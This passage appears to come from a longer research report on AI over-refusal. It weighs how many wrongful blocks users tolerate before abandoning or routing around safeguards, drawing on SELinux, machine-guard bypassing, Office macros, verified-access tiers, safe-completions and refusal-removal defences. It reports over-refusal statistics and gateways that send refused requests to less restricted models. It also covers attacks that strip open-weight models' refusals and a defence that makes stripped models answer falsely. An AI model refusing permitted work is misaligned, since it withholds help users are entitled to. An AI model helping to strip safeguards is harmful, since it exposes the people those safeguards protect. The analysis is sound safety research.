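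Researchers comparing August with September would need a comparison group, such as lawyers, who see the same new models and prices but whose work the biology filter rarely affects. Factors other than refusals could also affect which models people use. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June and Kimi K3 in July, prices change, and the government's restrictions on Fable 5 kept customers away from it for reasons unrelated to refusals.

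Suppose biologists sent 20% of their requests to open-weight models before the revision and 14% afterwards, while the lawyers' share fell from 10% to 9%. The estimated effect would be

(20 − 14) − (10 − 9) = 5 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the biologists' figure would have fallen by one point anyway, as the lawyers' did. A new open-weight model that was especially strong in biology would break that assumption and make the estimate unreliable.

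A randomised trial would be more convincing. Google tested its certificate warnings by showing different versions to randomly chosen Chrome users, and an AI provider could similarly assign customers at random to one of two classifiers. Both should catch the same share of harmful requests, but one should wrongly block fewer legitimate ones. If the provider instead raised the threshold for blocking, it might also keep customers who wanted help that it meant to refuse.

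The researchers should also record which models people switch to. Hugging Face's staff and Ng's team both found that an ordinary open-weight model was enough. If most blocked practitioners find the same, over-refusal could be driving a good deal of business away from hosted models while adding little to the demand for uncensored ones. It would add more if the ordinary open-weight models refused people too.

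None of the accounts of switching described here makes such a comparison. Hugging Face and Ng each report a single decision, Cisco Talos and SANS give advice, and 10a Labs counted applications without asking their developers what they had used before. A provider also cannot tell from a drop in requests whether a customer has changed models, finished a project or gone on holiday. A service such as OpenRouter can see which model a customer leaves and which one they choose instead, but not what they run on their own machines.

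The gateways that Talos recommends could supply some of the missing evidence. A gateway passes a request to the second model only after the first has refused it, so its log would record each substitution and the refusal that triggered it. Staff could read a sample of the refused requests and judge how many refusals were mistakes. The logs would still exclude any organisation that had stopped using the hosted model altogether.

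## How much friction can a safety default carry before it is removed?

Even if a provider learns why some customers left, it still needs to know how many wrongful refusals the others will tolerate. Nobody has measured that limit for AI models. But there are two theories from the late 2000s about when people stop cooperating with security rules, and German accident insurers have studied why factory workers disable the guards on their machines.

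### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on how much compliance would burden them personally and how much they would benefit from it. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people comply up to a certain point and then stop, as if each had a limited budget of effort for security.

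How much friction a safeguard can carry before people remove it depends partly on how much effort their other safeguards take. For example, an employee might be willing to spend 20 minutes a week on security. Logging in takes 12 minutes and encrypting files takes six. If the company adds a rule that takes five minutes, the total rises to 23, which is more than the employee will accept. The employee may then stop encrypting files, even though encryption is no harder than it was the week before.

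Interviews with 17 people can show that employees weigh the burden of security rules, but not how much patience they have for those rules or whether every rule draws on the same supply. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) later analysed interviews with 126 employees and again found that they saw security as conflicting with productive work. This supports the view that friction matters, but it doesn't show that following one rule leaves employees with less patience for another.

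Nobody can observe the budget directly either. If researchers infer its size from when people stop complying, the theory will fit any result. A fairer test would be to give half of a company's staff an extra, unrelated security task and see whether they become less likely to follow an old rule that hasn't changed.

The theory also fits practitioners less well than office workers. An employee who can't change a rule has to decide every day whether to obey it, whereas an administrator can switch a control off once and never deal with it again. Even an administrator with plenty of patience left might do that to save time.

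### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. On this view, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average user loses 0.1 hours a year, which is just under one second a day. Advice that takes each user more than a second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if the advice prevents every attack.

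Herley applies the same reasoning to phishing, which he estimates caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was about 2.2 minutes per user a year. A user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year to avoid that loss, about 164 times as much. Banks usually refunded stolen money, so users had little else to gain. Herley argues that users respond to the average harm rather than the worst case that experts tend to describe.

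The calculation depends on how often each attack succeeds, and Herley concedes that for most attacks nobody has that figure. He partly makes up for this by treating users' behaviour as evidence that the advice takes more effort than it is worth. That works only if users have a fair idea of the risk, which is part of what he is trying to show.

The harm that remains while a safeguard is in place can also be a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user, but he points out that criminals avoided faulty certificates because these would trigger the warning. If so, the warning was preventing one kind of attack, even though every warning that users saw was a false alarm. Herley accepts that browsers can't just drop certificates.

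Herley's examples are also about ordinary users whose losses are small. A company and its customers might lose 10,000 hours to a break-in. If an access control reduces the yearly chance of that by one percentage point, it saves 100 hours a year on average, enough to justify about two hours of friction every week. By Herley's formula, a very annoying control can therefore be worth keeping, as long as the person deciding counts everyone's losses.

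### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how these considerations interact. All its numbers are invented. Weekly friction is

actions × wrongful-block rate × minutes lost per block.

If a safeguard wrongly blocks 2% of a practitioner's 200 weekly actions and each block wastes 15 minutes, the practitioner loses 200 × 0.02 × 15 = 60 minutes a week, or 1.5 minutes per hour of a 40-hour week. If removing the safeguard takes five minutes and the practitioner sees no benefit in it, removal is worthwhile to them after about 3.3 working hours.

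Even if the safeguard were ten times as accurate, with a wrongful-block rate of 0.2%, friction would fall only to six minutes a week, and the practitioner would recover the time spent removing it within 33 working hours. Recovering that time would take more than a 50-week working year only if the practitioner expected less than one wrongful block in 30,000 actions, or about one every three years.

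Most practitioners presumably see some benefit in a safeguard. Suppose the practitioner thinks that removing it adds a 1% chance per year of an incident that would take 100 hours of their own time to sort out. That is an average loss of one hour a year. Suppose also that the employer forbids removal, has a 50% chance of discovering it within the year, and would impose a penalty that the practitioner considers as bad as losing 40 hours. The expected penalty is 20 hours.

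The practitioner may also be able to make a permanent scoped exception in two minutes. The table assumes that every block has a different cause and needs its own exception, so each block causes a two-minute delay instead of a 15-minute one.

| Minutes lost over a 50-week year | 2% wrongly blocked | 0.2% wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Endure every block | 3,000 | 300 |
| Repair each block with a scoped exception | 400 | 40 |
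| Remove, seeing no benefit in the safeguard | 5 | 5 |
| Remove, counting the lost protection | 65 | 65 |
| Remove, counting the lost protection and the penalty | 1,265 | 1,265 |

A practitioner who values the protection still removes the safeguard if the only alternative is to endure the blocks, because removal comes to fewer minutes at both error rates. If repair is possible, it is the best choice at 0.2%, at 40 minutes against 65 for removal. At 2%, repairs take 400 minutes, so the practitioner removes the safeguard unless the penalty for removing it is a real threat.

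If a single fault causes all the blocks, one two-minute exception ends them. Fixing the problem is then quicker than removing the safeguard, even for someone who thinks the safeguard is useless. But this is true only if the two minutes include diagnosing the fault, which was most of the work in repairing the mislabelled web directory under SELinux.

A penalty without an exception can keep the safeguard on, but it doesn't reduce the friction. At 0.2%, the practitioner accepts 300 minutes of blocks a year to avoid an expected loss of 1,265 minutes. At 2%, even this penalty doesn't keep the safeguard on. The penalty may also push people towards workarounds the employer is less likely to notice, such as a very broad exemption or another product.

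The model predicts more removal than the evidence shows. Most of the Fedora and Vista users who shared their settings kept SELinux or User Account Control on. Many of them may rarely have been blocked wrongly, or may never have worked out how much the blocks slowed them down. Others may not have known how to switch the safeguard off, in which case removing it would have taken them much longer than five minutes.

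### What happened to machine guards

A typical machine guard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker can defeat it by unscrewing the part that operates the switch from the door and leaving it in the switch, so the machine runs with the door open. *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2024), a draft of the international standard ISO 14119, defines "defeat" to include bypasses that need only everyday objects such as coins, adhesive tape or a screwdriver.

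The best-known estimate is that workers had bypassed about 37% of the safeguards on German metalworking machines. It comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a report for the German accident insurers, and is the average of 940 people's opinions about the share defeated permanently or temporarily. About two thirds of them were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other people attending training courses. The company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), from the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, called the 37% proven.

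Apfeld and colleagues also collected details of 202 machines on which inspectors had found, or staff had pointed out, a defeated safeguard. Defeating it took about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three quarters of the bypasses needed no special tool or key. A worker whom a guard delays by 12 minutes a week would therefore recover the time spent defeating it within a week. Operators most often named faster work as the benefit.

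On about 30% to 40% of the machines whose guards workers had defeated for production or set-up, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In 69% of cases where workers had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated when the machine went back to automatic production, so one task that was impossible with the guard working could leave workers unprotected during all the others.

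The operators also saw less benefit in the guards than the inspectors did. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger from the bypass at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues think operators underestimated the danger because they had often worked with bypassed guards without an accident. This counts against Herley's view that users understand risks better than the experts who advise them, although the experts' ratings aren't measurements of risk either. Accidents or near-accidents had happened on about 20% of the machines, but the bypass may not have caused all of them.

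These results fit the model, but they can't establish a threshold for how much friction workers accept before they defeat a safeguard. The detailed survey covered only machines with defeated safeguards, and nobody measured how many minutes a week workers had lost to each guard. Estimating the threshold would also have required data on similar machines whose guards were still working.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected estimates from 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% only for certain tasks. The estimate was 33% in companies where managers tolerated the practice and 22.9% where they didn't. Managers who forbid bypassing may reduce it, but the companies that didn't tolerate it also paid more attention to the problem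 when they bought machines, so their guards may have been less annoying to begin with.

The fall from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show that bypassing declined, because the earlier figure is a share of safeguards, the later one is a share of machines, and the later survey covered many more industries. Its respondents in wood and metal processing put the share of machines with bypassed safeguards at 39.6%.

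The kind of guard mattered too. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors, compared with 14.9% who said the same of devices such as light barriers. DGUV explains that workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance.

### Judging a guard by its worst task

The insurers' research institute turned these findings into a method for predicting whether workers will want to defeat a guard. DGUV's *MaSeM* describes a web application for using the method and reports that the method is now part of ISO 14119.

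For each guard, the assessor lists every task that people do behind it. Someone who knows the machine then rates each possible advantage of working without the guard, such as a better view or a faster pace, as none, slight or clear. The incentive to defeat the guard is low if there is no advantage and "present" if there is any. It is high if people can't do the task without defeating the guard or using an operating mode not meant for it.

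The method rates a guard by the task where it causes the most trouble, rather than by an average across tasks. Suppose a guard causes no trouble in production but makes set-up impossible, and set-up takes one hour a month. An average would make the incentive to defeat the guard look very low. The method rates that incentive as high, because a worker who defeats the guard for that hour may never restore it.

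*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a related tool in four companies, using a list of 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. For the same locked enclosure around a conveyor, the ratings depended on the task. Assessors rated the probability of bypassing as high when workers had to clear a jam but only moderate for weekly cleaning. These ratings are predictions, and the companies did not count how often workers bypassed the enclosure.

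The German method sets no percentage of lost time above which people will defeat a guard. DGUV says that an assessor who finds an incentive to defeat one cannot tell from that alone whether anyone will act on it, because that also depends on how frustrated individuals are and what the company tolerates. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) warns manufacturers that if defeating a guard takes little time or material, people may do it even when they gain little.

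### Limits on false alarms

Google requires any new check in the tools that search its programmers' code for likely mistakes to produce less than 10% "effective false positives", according to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, define these as reported problems on which the developer takes no positive action. The measure therefore includes correct warnings that developers ignore, but not mistaken ones that still lead to an improvement.

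Google chose the 10% rule to keep developers' trust, and it is not a measured point at which they stop reading warnings. Developers can also press a "Not useful" button, and the team responsible for the check then improves or removes it. A percentage rule like this is easier to apply to warnings than to blocks, because a developer can ignore a bad warning and carry on.

Google's limit has to be converted before it can be applied to over-refusal, because it is a share of warnings, whereas an over-refusal rate is a share of legitimate requests. The result depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose an AI provider receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches all 100. If wrongful blocks may make up at most 10% of all blocks, the filter can wrongly block about 11 requests, or 0.11% of the legitimate ones. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the same rule allows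 the filter to wrongly block about 0.001% of legitimate requests.

Doctors override drug alerts far more often than Google's rule would allow. Hospital prescribing software warns them about allergies, interactions and doses, and they can usually dismiss these warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found override rates from 49% to 96%. Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts and that about 53% of those overrides were appropriate.

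The alerts can stay on despite such rates because doctors usually aren't allowed to switch them off and dismissing one takes little time. A doctor who dismisses 60 useless alerts a week at five seconds each loses five minutes, while the practitioner in the model loses an hour to four wrongful blocks. Doctors may get so used to dismissing alerts that the alerts become useless long before the hospital removes them.

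### Why no single percentage carries over

The same wrongful-block rate can be trivial or intolerable, depending on how long each block takes to get past. In the model, a 2% rate means four wrongful blocks a week. If the practitioner can get past each one in 15 seconds, they lose a minute a week, but if each takes half a day, they lose two working days. The harm that the safeguard prevents varies just as widely.

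Timing matters because people remove safeguards at particular moments. Four 15-minute delays are a nuisance when spread over a quiet week, but during a break-in they give the intruder another hour, so a responder has good reason to look for a way around them immediately. If the responder then leaves the safeguard off, as most of the machine operators did, one incident can end the use of a safeguard that people had tolerated for months.

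Wrongful blocks may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose ten people share a server, and the safeguard wrongly blocks 2% of one person's actions and none of the others'. The average across the ten is 0.2%. But if that person is the administrator, the 2% rate determines whether the safeguard stays on, and switching it off removes the protection for all ten. The provider of a hosted AI model doesn't face quite this problem, because a biologist who is blocked can take their own work elsewhere but can't switch off the safeguard for other users.

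Even at the same refusal rate, a customer's decision to use a less restricted model also depends on how much that model slows work down and how much work has to move to it. Suppose a customer loses an hour a week to refusals from a hosted model, and the only less restricted model makes all work 5% slower. Moving everything to it would add two hours to a 40-hour week, so the customer is better off staying. But if the customer can send only the refused requests to the other model, the slowdown affects only those few requests, and using it becomes worthwhile.

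### What it would take to estimate a threshold for AI refusals

A provider would need to follow individual customers over time and learn how many of their legitimate requests its classifiers and models had refused, how many minutes the customer lost to each refusal, and what the customer did next. A customer might reword the request, apply for an exemption, send it to another model or leave altogether. The provider's logs would show the refusals, but customers would have to volunteer the rest.

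The study would need to include customers who stayed, to avoid the gap in the German data on defeated guards. Researchers should also ask customers at the start what they think the safeguards protect, what their employers allow and which other models they could use. Customers who were asked only after leaving might give answers that justify their decision.

A randomised trial with only two classifiers could show that refusals drive people away, but not how high a rate of wrongful refusals they would tolerate. To measure that, the provider would need several groups with different wrongful-refusal rates and equal protection against harmful requests. It could create them by giving some groups a more accurate classifier earlier than others, so that nobody got worse service than before. It should report the results separately for different kinds of users, such as biologists and security staff.

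The trial might not find a threshold. In the model without scoped exceptions, a practitioner who sees no benefit in the safeguard is better off removing it once more than about 0.003% of actions are wrongly blocked. The limit is about 0.04% for a practitioner who counts the lost protection, and about 0.8% for one who also counts the penalty. If a third of customers were of each kind, a third would leave at an error rate of 0.01%, two thirds at 0.1% and all at 1%. Real customers would differ in many more ways, so departures would probably rise gradually with the error rate. The provider would then have to decide how many departures it could accept, because no error rate would keep everyone.

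The same trial could also test the compliance budget theory if researchers recorded the other interruptions customers faced, such as approval prompts and repeated logins. If the theory is right, customers who face many interruptions should leave at a lower refusal rate than those who face few. Heavily interrupted customers might be less patient for other reasons, so a better test would also randomly vary the number of approval prompts.

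## Which designs have kept safeguards switched on?

Vendors have redesigned some unpopular safeguards to get in the way less, and others only to be harder to remove. SELinux on Android phones has been changed in both ways.

### Android gave owners no simple switch

Android's developers introduced SELinux over three releases in 2013 and 2014. According to the Android Open Source Project, version 4.3 ran SELinux in permissive mode. Version 4.4 enforced the policy on a few crucial services, such as those that install apps and manage the network. Version 5.0 enforced it everywhere, on more than 60 types of process. Smalley (2014) notes that Samsung's updates to version 4.3 already enforced the policy.

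The permissive stage let the developers find actions in the logs that the policy would have wrongly blocked, and correct the policy before it could stop anything on an owner's phone. They could also leave one type of process permissive while SELinux restricted the rest, so a service whose rules weren't ready didn't delay enforcement for the others.

Phone owners did none of this work. Android's rules for phone makers, copied in *Security Features*, require existing apps to keep working with SELinux on. They also forbid any visible message when SELinux blocks a violation, so owners don't see prompts to approve or warnings they might tire of. According to TechTarget's *How to manage and modify SE Android*, changing SELinux's mode can require root access (full administrative control), which phone makers don't support.

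It isn't clear how many Android phone owners get root access and weaken the policy, but doing so takes far more effort than typing `setenforce 0` on a server. Most of the difficulty now falls on phone makers, who have to write rules for their own hardware. Since Android 8.0, they can update their part of the policy separately, but a new version of Android may conflict with a maker's older rules.

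A phone maker can take on this work because it chooses most of the system's services and knows where their files are. Red Hat can't know that an administrator will move a website to an unusual directory. Phone owners also can't easily leave Android, since they would have to buy another phone. Customers of a hosted AI model can't switch off its safeguards either, but they can send a refused request to another model within seconds.

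### Linux removed one switch and kept the others

Fedora and the developers of the Linux kernel also removed one way of turning SELinux off, though mainly to stop attackers. The kernel keeps a table of the security checks it runs. As long as a system could turn SELinux off after the kernel had started, that table had to stay writable, and an attacker who could alter the kernel's memory might disable the checks. The Fedora Project's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* (2020) proposed removing this option so that the kernel could make the table read-only.

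The kernel's developers phased out the switch for disabling SELinux at runtime. Corbet (2023), in *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*, describes how they declared it obsolete in 2020, later made anyone who used it wait five seconds, and then raised the delay to 15. They removed it in version 6.4.

Smalley had objected to the delay when another developer, Paul Moore, proposed it, because Fedora's own installer used the old setting when somebody chose to install without SELinux. The delay would punish users for the distributor's choice, and many wouldn't know why their computers were slow to start. He preferred to let the setting quietly stop working. In Fedora's version, a machine with the old setting starts without loading a policy, so SELinux still blocks nothing.

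Cassell (2020) liked Fedora's proposal but pointed out that some real-time systems, which must respond within a guaranteed time, need SELinux completely off. Permissive mode doesn't help them because it still runs the checks, which take too long. Administrators can still turn SELinux off with an option that the kernel reads at start-up, but Cassell complained that such options are hard to manage automatically.

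Moore knew of only one person whose system had broken during the years-long withdrawal. It was a test machine, and the start-up option fixed it. Administrators can still turn off enforcement with `setenforce 0`, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that they will accept a safeguard they can't switch off.

### Making an exception easier than removal

Administrators have less reason to switch SELinux off if they can quickly permit the one action it wrongly blocks. One tool turns a logged denial into a rule that allows the action, and administrators can make a single service permissive. In the friction model, making a two-minute exception was better than removing the safeguard for anyone who valued the protection and was rarely wrongly blocked.

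Real exceptions can take much longer. In *Removing run-time disabling for SELinux in Fedora*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, jmclnx (2020) describes spending more than three days trying to get a network monitor to run under SELinux. The commenter wanted to keep SELinux on, tried at least five of its tools and still failed. If those were eight-hour days, the attempt took over 1,440 minutes. In the model, removal came to 1,265 minutes a year even for a practitioner who feared a penalty.

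Other readers' experiences in LWN's *Comments on "Removing run-time disabling for SELinux in Fedora"* (2020) suggest why exceptions are so hard to make. Many programs try an action, fail harmlessly and then try something else, so the policy's writers keep the log readable by telling SELinux not to record some of the denials they expect. This can also hide a denial that an administrator needs to see. One experienced administrator needed an exception that turned out to be three lines long. He generated a rule from the log, but his program still failed, and he spent three days discovering that SELinux was hiding another denial.

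Some readers who commented on an article about disabling SELinux could generate a rule but couldn't judge whether it was safe, and one feared giving malware full permissions without noticing. Another replied that adding an exception takes a couple of minutes and that the rules are easy to understand, which may be true for someone who already knows SELinux well. People who comment on an article like this are probably more frustrated than most.

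CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies in other countries recommend that vendors ship products with strict settings and publish "loosening guides", which explain in plain language what customers can relax and what risk each change brings. Many vendors publish hardening guides, which list the settings a customer should tighten, but the agencies point out that customers often don't know these guides exist and that attackers can use them to find insecure features.

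A loosening guide could help an administrator who can't judge a rule. It would help less if the administrator didn't know which safeguard was causing the problem, because they wouldn't know which guide to open. The agencies recommend the idea as good practice, not as the result of a trial.

### Withdrawing a default to repair it

In 2022 Microsoft published something close to a guide for loosening a new safety default, but only after the default had caused trouble. Office documents can contain macros, small programs that attackers have used to spread malware since the 1990s. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet unless the user or an administrator made an exception.

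The block also stopped legitimate work. Ducklin (2022), in *Office macro security*, explains that many organisations kept shared documents on cloud services, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive. Office treated these files as coming from the internet unless the organisation had marked the servers as trusted. Organisations complained, and Microsoft withdrew the block within about 20 weeks of announcing it. Microsoft promised changes "to enhance usability" and announced on July 20 that it was resuming the rollout, which began a week later.

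Microsoft seems to have fixed mainly the instructions. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* (2022) found about a thousand new words in them, mostly a table of ways to get past the block for documents that people want to open. Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked* explains how to trust a single file, a folder or a publisher. These exceptions differ greatly in scope. Trusting a folder allows every macro saved there, so Microsoft advises it only if every file in the folder is trustworthy.

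Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* shows that the block has since remained the default. Microsoft's temporary withdrawal of the block may have helped keep it on, although Office Watch called the withdrawal an overreaction that showed little regard for customers. Without it, the organisations that complained might have turned the block off and never turned it back on, much as Check Point's customers seem to have carried insecure firewall settings into newer versions. We can't test this explanation without knowing how many organisations have since disabled the block or trusted a folder that holds nearly all their files.

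Attackers cut back on macros before Microsoft had finished blocking them. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that their use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint, which sells email security, attributes the drop to Microsoft's announcements, the first of which, in October 2021, covered an older kind of Excel macro. However, a few large criminal groups can shift these figures by changing their methods.

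The fall in macros also doesn't mean that attacks became rarer. Campaigns using other file types, such as Windows shortcuts and archives that hide where a document came from, rose by nearly 175% over the same months. If attackers had started with 100 macro campaigns and 50 of the other kind, they would have ended with 34 and about 137, raising the total from 150 to about 171. Attackers responded to the block by switching to other methods, as practitioners do when a safeguard stops them.

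### Relaxed limits for verified users

Microsoft's exceptions mostly depend on where a file came from, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions based on who is asking. Both companies refuse fewer security requests from customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. They can use a business registration or a professional certificate to check a customer's claim to be a defender.

OpenAI used to call its programme Trusted Access for Cyber. To show how the programme worked with GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the example of a request for a working demonstration of a known software flaw. The default model would either flag the chat or offer defensive help, such as a scanner to find vulnerable versions. OpenAI has since made the programme part of a security suite called Daybreak, with two levels of access. Anthropic replaced its single level with three on October 6, 2026, according to its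 *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attack exercises and exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
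| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | None given |

Approval doesn't reduce refusals on every model. OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra and requires Red access for anything more permissive. Individuals can't apply for Red, so independent researchers generally face the same refusals as everyone else on that model. Anthropic's programme covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but doesn't list Fable, one of the two models that refused Hugging Face's requests. It also changes only the safeguards for security work, so it doesn't reduce refusals of biology requests.

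OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default. An administrator chooses which users or projects may have them, and developers can then adjust the setting for each request. This keeps the exception narrow, because applications that don't need reduced refusals keep the standard safeguards. But approved users can also be refused by mistake if they forget the setting or use the wrong project. In Anthropic's higher tiers, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

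Anthropic acknowledges two of security staff's complaints. High demand is pushing reviews for Red Team access past the two-week target, and approved users may still be refused help with work their tier allows. In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) described a form for reporting such mistakes and wrote that its staff would review the reported block. The review may improve the safeguard later, but the user still has to finish the job in the meantime.

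Anthropic approves some applicants quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by the company's safeguards one morning and approved three hours later. It suggests that a public record of security work probably helped. If so, a company's in-house defenders, who may publish nothing, could find it harder to get approved than a well-known researcher with the same skills.

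Even the two-day target is too slow for someone who first applies during an attack. Hugging Face's intruder spread through its systems over a weekend. Verified access can help in such an emergency only if the organisation has applied for it and turned it on beforehand.

Security firms need separate approval from Anthropic to use Claude for client security work, and OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal use. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A team whose logs contain live passwords may still prefer to run a model on its own machines.

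Many of these requirements exist because an approved account would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys even at the lowest tier. Each precaution makes theft harder and adds work for honest customers.

Neither company gives a refusal rate for approved users or compares how many of them stay with how many unapproved users leave. Without those figures, we can't tell whether verified access keeps practitioners from switching or mostly helps those who had already decided to stay.

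### Partial help in place of refusal

A model can also give everyone the safe part of an answer, without checking who they are. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with a method called safe-completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI had previously taught its models to either help fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The older model o3 answered a detailed question about igniting fireworks material, but refused when the same question sounded more suspicious. The answer gave away details that could cause harm, and the refusal gave an honest user no help.

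The new training judges the reply instead of the request. One grader scores how helpful the reply is and another scores how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. The training then rewards the model according to

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Some invented scores show how this favours partial help.

| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
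| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal earns little, so the model learns to offer whatever it safely can. But as the last row shows, a reply that breaks the policy slightly can earn more than one that follows it completely, if the extra detail makes the reply much more useful.

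To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to requests on subjects related to wrongdoing. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They rated the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

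Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave a less encouraging result for honest users. In the controlled test, helpfulness rose only slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests. It rose most, by more than one point on a four-point scale, for requests that the grader classed as malicious, because the old model had refused those. Some of those users may have been honest, since Yuan and colleagues say their classifier tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious.

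The safe-completion model also did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe, as we would expect if the training tolerates small violations. On 620 biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways.

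Partial help keeps a safeguard out of the user's way only if the safe part is what the user needed. A defender looking for vulnerable machines can use the scanner that GPT-5.5 offers, but a tester hired to prove that an attack works can't do that with a scanner. None of these experiments measured whether users finished their work or took it elsewhere.

Later research has also tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model explain its refusals and suggest alternatives. A user who learns why a request failed may be able to reword it sooner. But the method doesn't change which requests the model refuses, so it would still refuse the same legitimate ones.

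### Models that resist removal

Developers of open-weight models can't withhold access or turn the safeguards back on, so some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach spreads the tendency to refuse more widely through the model, and another trains the model against simulated attempts at removal. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews these defences and finds that attackers who adapt to them often succeed. In one defence's own evaluation, between 49% and 68% of attempts still succeeded.

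Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that people will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the altered model less useful. The method trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give convincing wrong answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests once its refusals are gone. It met the study's targets on seven of eight models. After the refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to such requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for altered models without the defence.

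Persistent testers could still recover correct information. With one model they reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, and they recovered considerably more from some other models. The defence also fails if the developer has already published an undefended version of the same model.

False answers could also hurt people who meant no harm. A chemist might turn to an altered model because the original refused a legitimate safety question, then act on a false answer that looked genuine. Russinovich acknowledges that using the method safely would require stronger checks on the false content than the study provides.

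Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. Russinovich notes that this must also happen before release and could be combined with the other defences. A developer could then relax the model's refusals on the filtered subject, because a mistaken answer would reveal less. But filtering could also remove knowledge that a biologist legitimately needs, and verifying the biologist's identity wouldn't restore it.

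Making a model's refusals harder to remove doesn't make them more accurate. Russinovich's method is designed to keep the released model's refusals close to the original's, so it also keeps most of the mistaken ones. A security analyst whom the model wrongly refuses would be refused about as often as before, and could still send the work to a different model without modifying either one. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 after other models refused them, so making those models' refusals harder to remove would have made no difference.
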